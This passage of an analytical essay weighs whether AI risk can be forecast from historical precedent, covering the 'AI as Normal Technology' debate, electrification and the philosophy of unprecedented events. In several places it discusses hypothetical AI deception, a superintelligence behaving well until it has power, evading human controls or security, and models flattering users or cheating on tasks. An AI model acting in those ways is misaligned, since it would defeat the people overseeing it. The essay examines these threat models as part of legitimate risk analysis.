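Another of their reasons is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they make the milder claim that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which is reasonable. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or practically nothing should say 1 percent. In any case, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the tournament scored forecasts for dates after 2030 by how well people predicted one another's answers.

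Later evidence suggests an error in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. But the superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6 percent, and AI did reach that standard by then. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

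This matters because the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction depended partly on their doubts about progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform society as deeply, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, though the two questions were worded slightly differently. This does not prove that the original figure was too low overall, since the superforecasters may also have been too pessimistic about how people would cope with such AI.

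Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them off their list. They explain that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable principle for deciding what to do when evidence is missing, but it can't show how large a risk is. It also treats building superintelligence as a default that needs no defence. People who might die if it went wrong could reply that the belief that it will be safe is also controversial, and that reasonable people can reject it.

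### What numbers are still good for

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor give up on probabilities too quickly. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, she argues that probabilities help people say what they mean, think about events that have no clear reference class, and answer for their mistakes.

Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, and a number at least shows how far apart two people are. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor illustrates this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, astonished experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. If she had said only that she was optimistic, without giving a figure, nobody would have noticed that she and the experts disagreed.

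Hickman's example shows another use for numbers, though not quite as she intended. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10 percent. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and now raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given the attack an 80 percent chance and raises their estimate of catastrophe only to 10.2 percent. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows what each person had expected.

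The first person's figures cannot all be right, however. If there is a 1 percent chance of an event that would make the chance of catastrophe one in 1,000, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times what that person said. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely". People can use even made-up numbers to find contradictions in someone's beliefs, though consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

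Hickman cites Ukraine as an example of accountability in forecasting. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were writing that it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast succeeded, but wars are common and the question was settled within weeks, whereas AI extinction has no precedent and forecasts of it cannot be tested so quickly.

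Hickman's argument works better for the steps that might lead to disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that hardly any evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was describing a year of huge advances in AI's autonomy, its ability to carry out cyberattacks and its contribution to AI research. People can forecast developments like these, say beforehand how each would change their view of the larger risk, and later check who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, so they and Hickman nearly agree on this point.

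### Sceptics since 2024

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case but draws its conclusions more carefully. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums, and later records would have exposed a bad estimate. A claim that there is a 30 percent chance AI will destroy humanity is harder to test, because survival is consistent with it and extinction may leave nobody to check. The essay still says that AI risk deserves attention. Governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one, for example by funding several approaches at once and starting with cheap, reversible measures.

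Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Barnett and colleagues, whose main complaint is that the pessimists' theory is untestable, call it a poor basis for public policy. They think the most plausible future risks are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems", such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. Looking for precedents is a reasonable way to choose which risks to work on first, but it would miss any dangers that appear only in more capable systems, as the pessimists believe some will.

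Kapoor and Narayanan have since relied less on the argument that forecasting fails. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities set it apart from earlier technologies and justify extraordinary regulation. They reply that restrictions need a stronger justification when they come before any demonstrated harm, and stronger still when something less restrictive would work. Governments could guard against biological attacks, for instance, by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders. They also accept some milder measures, such as testing models before release so that defenders have time to prepare. This position is more flexible than their 2024 one, and a person could accept much of it while thinking the risk is fairly high.

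Their longest statement, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), repeats that there is no useful reference class for AI risk and calls catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this, though research might equally show that it is not zero. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Much of their list meets that standard, including early warning systems and whistleblower protection.

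But they also advise governments to cautiously pursue some policies that could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging the release of open models. To recommend these policies, they need some view of how likely a superintelligence is, and they base that view largely on precedents such as the slow spread of electricity.

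## The view that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because electricity, computers and the internet each took that long. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving for many years, have uses in most industries, and are most beneficial in combination with other inventions. The continuity view is that AI will affect society much as these technologies did. This view loses most of its support if no past case is evidence about AI.

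In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI differs from past technologies in obvious ways, but they expect established patterns to hold for it "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". To change their minds, a critic therefore has to do more than say that AI is new, and point to something about it that would break the pattern.

### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard theory of how innovations spread, and divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* give each stage its own speed limits, roughly as follows:

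| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | Companies build products, such as AI code editors | A method that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People need time to learn what a tool is good for and where it is unsafe |
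| Adaptation | Firms, laws and social norms change to suit the technology | Reorganising a firm or passing a law takes years |

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a method into a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could play chess better than any person after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But their progress took more than two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill someone.

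Adoption can also be slower than it looks. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deploying a product from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a model that reasons at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of them used such models on any given day.

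### How American factories went electric

The main precedent is the electric motor. In 1880, a typical American factory had a single waterwheel or steam engine. It turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Managers had to put the machines where the shafts could reach them, even if another order would have suited the work better.

Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. Manufacturers first put an electric motor in a factory in about 1884, using one large motor to turn the old shafts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. Steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power that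 drove machinery in 1900, but by 1929 electric motors supplied more than three-quarters.

The benefits were slow to arrive but then came quickly. By Devine's figures, output per hour rose 87 percent in the forty years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that 13 of 14 major industry groups took part in the acceleration, which suggests a common cause.

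They explain the delay mainly by the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Attaching a motor to the old shafts saved little. The large savings came from single-storey buildings in which materials moved steadily from one machine to the next, and few owners wanted to pay for one while their existing plant was serviceable. Electricity from regional power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. An investment boom in the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants.

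But electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the restrictions that followed, and hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and reorganised the work. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes coincided with electrification.

Britain's Parliament created a national electricity board only in 1926, and most of the grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, because they could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. American adoption was slow partly because the Americans went first. If one law firm can copy another's way of using AI, later adopters may not need decades either.

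When David and Wright wrote about computers in 1999, computers had done surprisingly little for productivity. They thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed. They did not think it showed that productivity had to surge, or how fast computers would spread. Computers had spread at almost exactly the same rate as electric motors did between 1899 and 1914, but David and Wright warned that such matches are usually coincidences. Narayanan and Kapoor go further by predicting that AI will take decades. Several technologies did take that long, but they support the prediction only if AI faces similar causes of delay.

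### Why they think deployment matters most

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. A new ability affects society only after a long chain of decisions, and people can intervene at each one. Many limits on an AI system, such as laws, permissions and the time an experiment takes, are also outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

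Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that a system would have to do well in smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail at once, and its makers would redesign it. Risk pessimists would reply that a smarter system might behave well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can deceive people, but they treat this as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine the inner workings of a system they suspect.

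Narayanan and Kapoor also use precedent to address the problem of companies neglecting safety as they race each other. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and early aviation companies all did this, and regulators stopped them by making them pay for the harm. However, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and this kind of regulator is hardest to imagine for competition between armies.

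Narayanan and Kapoor also repeat that AI risk has no useful reference class, which seems odd in an essay that relies so heavily on precedent. The two positions are partly compatible, because electrification shows how quickly firms reorganise but provides very little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will have time to keep control because AI will spread slowly, so their view of the risk depends partly on the precedent.

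### What they mean by "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a word that has caused a good deal of confusion. They consider AI important, since they compare it to electricity, and they do not mean that its effects are predictable. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have foreseen from the technology, and chatbots have already surprised most observers by worsening some users' delusions.

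In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue only that AI deserves the same treatment as other powerful general-purpose technologies. They are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would not convey their opposition to people who treat AI as an exception. This answers *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author thinks "normal" is the wrong word for the systems Narayanan himself foresees, which could advise chief executives on most of their big decisions.

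Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis very weak, and almost a tautology to anyone who shares their outlook. That description fits their claim that AI affects society through its use, but not their claims that the effects will take decades or that people can stay in control without any technical breakthrough. A reader can accept the first claim and still want evidence for the other two.

They also limit how far ahead they look, and do not try to describe what comes after the advanced AI discussed in their essay. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

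### Replies that name a difference

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. They argue that AI can spread without waiting for institutions. A hospital that buys software to detect sepsis has to hold meetings, hire technicians and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how much AI changed treatment.

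This is a real difference from electrification, because the doctor has no old factory to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it. They write that people in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone at once. But they think this has made AI spread only slightly faster, since habits and organisations still change slowly.

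Alexander and colleagues have a better argument about who adopts AI first. In their forecast, the important early users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation. If those models speed up AI research, the companies could build far more capable systems while hospitals and law firms were still reorganising to use AI. The history of electricity could then be very useful for predicting how hospitals adopt AI but not for predicting what happens when the danger is greatest.

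They also question the lesson of self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. Future AI systems might learn from much less data than current ones do. A commenter who had taught people to ride motorcycles pointed out that learners already seem to know how to balance and lean, so they don't start from nothing. That weakens the comparison with teenagers, but it does not show that AI systems will always need so much data.

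Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect people from AI with the methods that already work against hackers, such as giving each program only the access it needs. Alexander and colleagues also object to this proposal, because these methods rest on the assumptions that attackers have modest resources and that the tools are not themselves plotting against their owner. A hostile superintelligence would break both assumptions. They compare it to a national intelligence agency, against which a good password offers little protection. This is a strong objection to relying on ordinary cybersecurity if such a system could exist and would be hostile.

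Derek Thompson, a journalist who wants extraordinary regulation of AI, accepts the continuity view of the economy. When he wrote in 2026, growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. His objection is about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, so the slow spread of electricity is no reason to worry less about misuse.

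### Replies that only say AI is different

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes both specific and general objections. It questions whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity, because selling human thought and creativity as a commodity is "normal until it isn't". It also says that everything stays the same until it changes. That is true, but it could have been said of any technology, including the many that did follow the usual pattern, and it gives no way to tell when the pattern will break.

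The same essay does argue that AI differs from earlier technologies in one important way, which is that they helped people think, while AI can do the thinking itself. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will move into specifying tasks and supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. If AI can specify and supervise too, the factory is a poor precedent. But it is less clear why AI's ability to think would make a court change its procedures any faster. The author says that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about how slowly AI will spread, but that the slow pace would be evidence about institutions, not about AI.

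Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Unknowability is at least a property of AI, but connecting it to a particular forecast takes further argument. It could even slow adoption, because hospitals are wary of tools they can't check. Thompson does connect it to misuse, arguing that governments cannot prepare for an ability nobody knows about.

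### Whether the critics talk past them

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander and colleagues point by point. They wrote in the guide that the response "mostly talks past us", because some questions it treats as central are not central to them. They prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a disagreement about human limits. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and colleagues answered that there is no reason to think evolution made human brains as good as possible at forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so people forecasting better than their ancestors did is consistent with their view.

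*AI is not normal technology* objects that this definition counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in people. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued for years that they beat computers alone. By about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, unlike forecasting, chess rewards fast calculation. People can test that prediction, and the essay argues that the evidence is already going against it.

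The complaint that the two sides are talking past each other is less convincing on self-improvement. Alexander and colleagues consider this the main disagreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a system that improves its own design still cannot remove obstacles outside it. They also wrote in September 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving self-improvement. By 2026, according to *AI is not normal technology*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code, though writing code is only part of research.

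Alexander and colleagues think a superintelligence could overcome many outside obstacles, for example by getting officials to cut red tape. That assumes a company can build one before the obstacles stop it, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. But the claim that AI companies will be the fastest adopters is about deployment, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's own subject. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

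## Whether "unprecedented" can be stated coherently

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics say that nothing like AI has happened before, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer that powerful new technologies have arrived many times. Both claims can be true, because whether AI is new depends on how it is described. Until recently nobody had built a machine that could discuss almost any subject in plain English, but people have been building machines to do human work for centuries. Practically anything can be described as new or as familiar in this way. This description-relativity is a serious problem for the novelty objection, since someone who calls AI unprecedented may be revealing only which description they prefer.

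### Single events and kinds of event

Historians and philosophers were arguing about whether events are unique long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1961 Carey Joynt and Nicholas Rescher pointed out that every event is unique as an individual, and that people make it one of many by classifying it. The First World War happened only once, but calling it a war groups it with thousands of others. Explaining it also requires classifying something. A historian who thinks railway timetables hurried governments into fighting relies on a general idea about how people decide under time pressure.

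Every event is unique in the sense that it will never happen again exactly, so this kind of uniqueness can't support the novelty objection. For example, it is easy to predict tomorrow's breakfast even though this morning's will never be repeated.

Historians tend to object that an event can also be the only one of its kind, which is a stronger claim. Joynt and Rescher allowed for something similar. They thought historians borrow established laws from other subjects but also produce generalisations of their own that hold only for a certain period. For example, a bad harvest often led to bread riots in eighteenth-century France, but it doesn't today. Joynt and Rescher thought these limits in time make history unique.

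People who think AI is too new for precedent to apply have a more promising argument. They can accept that electrification followed a pattern but argue that the pattern held only while people did all the thinking. They then have to explain what kept the pattern going and why AI would end it.

Fales (1980), in *Uniqueness and Historical Laws*, argues that historical events are unique in a stronger, nontrivial sense, which makes the philosopher Carl Hempel's model of explanation inapplicable to them. In that model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Part of Fales's case is that people act for reasons, and he sees grounds for denying that explanations by reasons reduce to explanations by causes.

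Even if Fales is right, his argument gives the novelty objection little support, because it applies to every historical event, including the electrification of American factories. An argument from precedent also doesn't need a strict law. Schaumann correctly guessed from the tails of mice that meperidine relieves pain, though he had no law connecting the two.

### Similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by attacking the idea of similarity. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, first published in English in 1970, asks what people mean when they call two things similar. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything else, but if two things must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

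Counting shared properties doesn't show how similar two things are. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so being red is the same as belonging to the class of red things. In a world of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes, one containing just that pair and one containing all three. In a world of *n* objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because a class containing both can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 objects. This number is the same for every pair, so by this count AI has as much in common with electricity as with anything else.

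Most of these classes are useless, and the obvious remedy is to count only the properties that matter. Goodman replies that which properties matter depends on who is comparing things and why. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may judge how alike the suitcases are by their colour and shape, the pilot by their weight, and the owners by their destination.

The psychologist Amos Tversky built this dependence into a formula. If *A* and *B* are the features of two things, their similarity is

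θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*).

The first term covers the features the two things share, and the other two cover the features that only one of them has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky also found that people's judgements depend on what else is in the comparison. People tend to overlook a feature shared by everything on a list until someone adds an item that lacks it. On a list of AI, electricity and aviation, hardly anyone would remark that companies sell all three. If we add the rise of human beings, this looks like a good reason to group the first three together. The formula is precise, but, as Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010) warns, its result depends entirely on the features and weights people put into it.

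The pilot's judgement still isn't arbitrary. Once the question is whether the plane can take off, weight matters and colour doesn't, whatever anyone prefers. Goodman compares similarity with motion, which makes sense as long as people know what a thing is moving in relation to. But he sees one difference, which is that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" superfluous, since two things that are similar in being red are simply both red.

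If someone says that AI is unprecedented in being able to design its own successor, they mean that nothing earlier could do so. That may be important, but the word "unprecedented" adds only emphasis.

The novelty objection faces a dilemma. The claim that AI is unprecedented is true but empty if the description is fine enough to make everything unprecedented, and false if it is coarse enough to make nothing unprecedented. Evolving Thoughts quotes a passage in which Plato's character Protagoras recognizes both sides of this problem. He observes that anything resembles anything else in some way, even white and black, but adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small resemblance, or unlike because of one small difference.

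### A Greek exit from the euro

No country had ever given up the euro when forecasters considered a Greek exit in 2015. According to *Forecasts about Greek eurozone exit*, a Dawn news article from that year, statisticians would have called the odds impossible to calculate, but economists and strategists still gave quite precise ones.

Two publications bearing Philip Tetlock's name differ on whether events can be unique. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Greek exit while discussing risks that are unique and have no reference class. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a list of advice from Good Judgment, the forecasting company he co-founded, includes the rule that nothing is completely unique and advises forecasters to look for comparisons even for the standoff between Athens and its creditors. The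 same list ends with a remark by the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke that "two cases will never be exactly the same".

Tetlock isn't contradicting himself, because whether Greece's situation had a precedent depends on how it is described. Greece would have been the first country to leave the euro, but the Czechs and Slovaks had already split a shared currency in 1993, and many other indebted governments had argued with their creditors.

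Which description to use depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Someone asking whether Greece and its creditors would reach a deal could learn from other debt negotiations, where both sides also had a lot to lose if the talks failed. Someone asking what would happen to Greek bank accounts after an exit would do better to look at Argentina, which forcibly converted dollar deposits into pesos in 2002. Knowing that nobody had left the euro before would not help much with either question.

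The Money Illusion's *Lessons from Greece* quotes a Bloomberg article recalling that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had called Greece's exit from the euro "just a matter of time". A few months later Greece and its creditors agreed on a bailout, and Greece stayed. Anyone who had expected the talks to go as debt talks usually do would have made a better prediction than Greenspan, though a single outcome can't show that other debt talks were the right comparison.

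Mellers and colleagues draw on a larger record, four years of forecasting tournaments in which volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. The team's combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent about 86 percent of the time. The chapter uses the word "unique" loosely for these events. One question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, and Russia had inaugurated presidents before. The results show that people can forecast events that are unique only in their details.

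Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, accepts that some questions are much harder to forecast. On whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, he says he can't do much better than a probability somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Even if uniqueness is a matter of degree, some cases can be so unusual that comparisons give almost no help. The choice of comparison also affects any estimate that people derive from past cases. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, got starting estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

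### How a new thing looks afterwards

Yudkowsky has complained about people who use coarse descriptions to avoid being surprised. In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he goes through an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to have huge effects on the economy for years before anyone built a superintelligence. Christiano had written that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI.

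Yudkowsky answers that such statements are often true, but not in the way the speaker imagined. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, there was a pile that could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew slightly slower.

He therefore guarantees that after any fast takeoff (a very quick jump from modest AI to AI that transforms the world), someone will be able to look back at the earlier systems and call it "not unprecedented". This is almost certainly right, for a general reason given by Goodman, who is sure the future will resemble the past but not sure how. If you plot some measurements on a graph, some curve will pass through all of them and the next point, wherever it falls.

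So finding a predecessor proves very little. The nearly finished pile in Chicago contained almost everything in the finished one, but it could not sustain a chain reaction, and a sustained reaction was what people would have wanted to be warned about. A predecessor is useful as a precedent only if it had some of the effect in question, or at least some of what produces it.

If anyone can find a resemblance between AI and what came before, anyone can also find a difference. So a risk pessimist who says that no technology was ever quite like AI has said as little as someone who says that AI resembles what came before.

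### Unique for now

In 1998, the philosopher of history Aviezer Tucker proposed that an event is unique in an interesting sense when asking why it happened leaves the possible explanations wide open. He thought it uninteresting that an event is an individual or that it differs from others. He also distinguished events that are unique relative to the current state of science from events that are unique absolutely.

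Scientists often get rid of relative uniqueness by finding that the event recurs. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell picked up radio pulses so regular that her colleagues half-jokingly considered aliens. Within weeks she found a second source in another part of the sky, and the two became the first known examples of a new kind of star. Sometimes scientists learn that what they were trying to explain doesn't exist, as astronomers did with the network of canals on Mars. They can also explain a strange event by breaking it into simpler parts, as investigators do when they trace an unheard-of accident to ordinary facts about metal and heat.

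People who say that AI has no precedent can usually support only a claim of relative uniqueness, meaning that they have looked for a similar case and not found one. This doesn't show that no parallel is possible, and researchers may find one as they study more systems or better understand the existing ones. But people have to make decisions with the science they have. If an AI could cause a catastrophe next year, a precedent that historians might recognise afterwards would not help anyone prevent it.

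### Simon's "unprecedented change"

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, has made the best attempt at an absolute notion of the unprecedented. His *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* contrasts two ways of imagining the future. In the older one, which he associates with the Enlightenment, a single subject such as humanity or freedom develops through stages, each growing out of the last. In the newer one, which he thinks has gained ground since the 1940s, a sudden event removes the subject altogether. Unprecedented change therefore replaces the subject, as when non-human beings replace humans, whereas ordinary change alters the subject's condition, as when factory workers get shorter hours.

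In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) describes unprecedented change as "a singular event expected to defy all previous human experience". He considers the creation of a superintelligence the most illustrative example, because humans might be unable to understand its consequences. He also warns against searching for the origins of a new danger, because he thinks that the further back people trace its history, the more it looks like business as usual and the less urgently they act.

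This is much more specific than saying that AI is different, but it doesn't escape the dilemma. Simon groups superintelligence with global nuclear war and runaway climate change because each could push humanity past a point of no return. That puts superintelligence in a class of threats. None of the three has happened, so none is a precedent for how such an event turns out. But people have been trying to prevent nuclear war for about eighty years, and under Simon's description that effort is a possible precedent for preventing the other two.

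He also finds unprecedented changes in the past, which would mean that unprecedented change itself has precedents. One of his examples is the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that human rights were invented in the 1970s and did not develop out of older ideas. Another is the campaign to remove statues of the colonialist Cecil Rhodes. The campaign's supporters no longer see themselves as the sort of people who could have put the statues up.

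Simon could answer that these are changes in how people see themselves, and that replacing the human species would be far more drastic. That is true, but the distinction depends on describing the events more finely. Under a coarser description, even replacement has a precedent, since the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory.

He is describing how Western societies now imagine the future, not trying to predict it. He writes that it doesn't matter to his argument whether any of these events will take place, and he could be entirely right even if AI turned out to be unremarkable. Someone who uses his concept to dismiss precedents is using it for a purpose he didn't design it for.

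His warning about origins is also doubtful as a point about evidence. People can trace every step that led to a thing and still be alarmed by it. The Chicago pile had a long, well-documented history in physics, yet it did something no earlier pile had done.

The idea that the subject itself might change has some merit, because many precedents depend on humans making the decisions. American factories, for example, electrified slowly because their owners did not want to scrap buildings that still worked. If AI systems took over such decisions, that precedent would lose much of its force. But this change would weaken only the inferences that depend on human decision-makers.

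### Unprecedented for a given question

Biologists regularly deal with one-off events, such as the origin of a new species or trait. Drawing on Tucker, Buskell and Currie (2021) find in *Uniqueness in the life sciences* that people commonly react to claims that an event is unique with pessimism about explaining it. The question in their title, how the elephant got its trunk, is a good test of whether that pessimism is justified.

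No other living animal has a nose like an elephant's trunk. But a trunk has no bones and works by muscles pushing against one another, much like a tongue or an octopus's arm. The octopus is therefore a useful precedent for explaining how a limb without bones can lift a log, but we can learn almost nothing from it about why a nose grew so long.

This suggests a usable definition: a case is unprecedented for a given question if no past case shares the causal features on which the answer depends. The level of detail needed to describe a case therefore depends on the question. The description must include those features and can omit everything else, as Schaumann could omit the fact that morphine comes from poppies. A past case that shares only some of the features is a partial precedent and deserves partial weight.

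People need some idea of the causes before they can use this definition. Goodman noticed the same thing about experiments. Two runs always differ somehow, so scientists need at least part of a theory before they can tell whether the second run repeats the first. With AI, people may not know which features matter, in which case they don't know whether there is a precedent, which is different from knowing that there isn't one.

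Once AI can help hospitals and government agencies, how quickly they change will depend largely on the same delays that slowed the adoption of electricity and computers, such as retraining staff and reorganising work. AI therefore has precedents on this question.

Yudkowsky agrees, despite his pessimism. He said in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went to bureaucracy, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference. Some of that time is also spent testing the vaccine in people, which officials can't speed up much. He even expects the world economy to stay on its usual path until the world ends abruptly. But he thinks the delays will last only until an AI can get around the bureaucracy. So a precedent can fail even when all the old causes are still present, if a new cause overrides them.

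AI is unprecedented, at least for now, when the question is how fast it would improve if it redesigned itself and its successors did the same. The answer depends on what happens when the designer is also the thing it is designing. Yudkowsky points out that people have no experience of this, because they can't read their own source code or make copies of themselves to experiment on. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people took part in every round and limited the pace. Claude Code writes most of its own code, which is a closer precedent but still a partial one. So nobody can infer the speed of improvement from past cases, but that doesn't mean it would be fast.

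The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about the causes, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones but have had far less effect on the planet. Yudkowsky treats this as a precedent for AI because it suggests a small change in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. Christiano thinks the precedent is weak because evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, and he expects the qualities that designers aim for to improve fairly steadily.

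Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, in which someone notices that conditions are different and goes back to a comfortable default. That is too harsh, because Christiano names a cause and explains how it would change the outcome. But he also needs evidence that the cause works as he says. If it does, abilities that developers deliberately pursue should improve in small steps, and most sudden jumps should be in abilities nobody was aiming for.

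Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a counterexample. He thinks it contained very little new technology, yet it broke the trend in the ability its makers were trying to improve. Little money had gone into Go programs before then, so a sudden rise in spending might explain part of the jump.

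## Whether claims of novelty have a track record of their own

When people disagree about causes, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do, it may help to look at who makes claims of novelty and how often they are right. Many people have said that a coming event would be unlike anything before it, and many of those events have since happened or failed to happen. If such people were usually wrong, even someone who knew nothing about AI would have a reason to doubt the next person who made such a claim.

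### An argument on a mailing list

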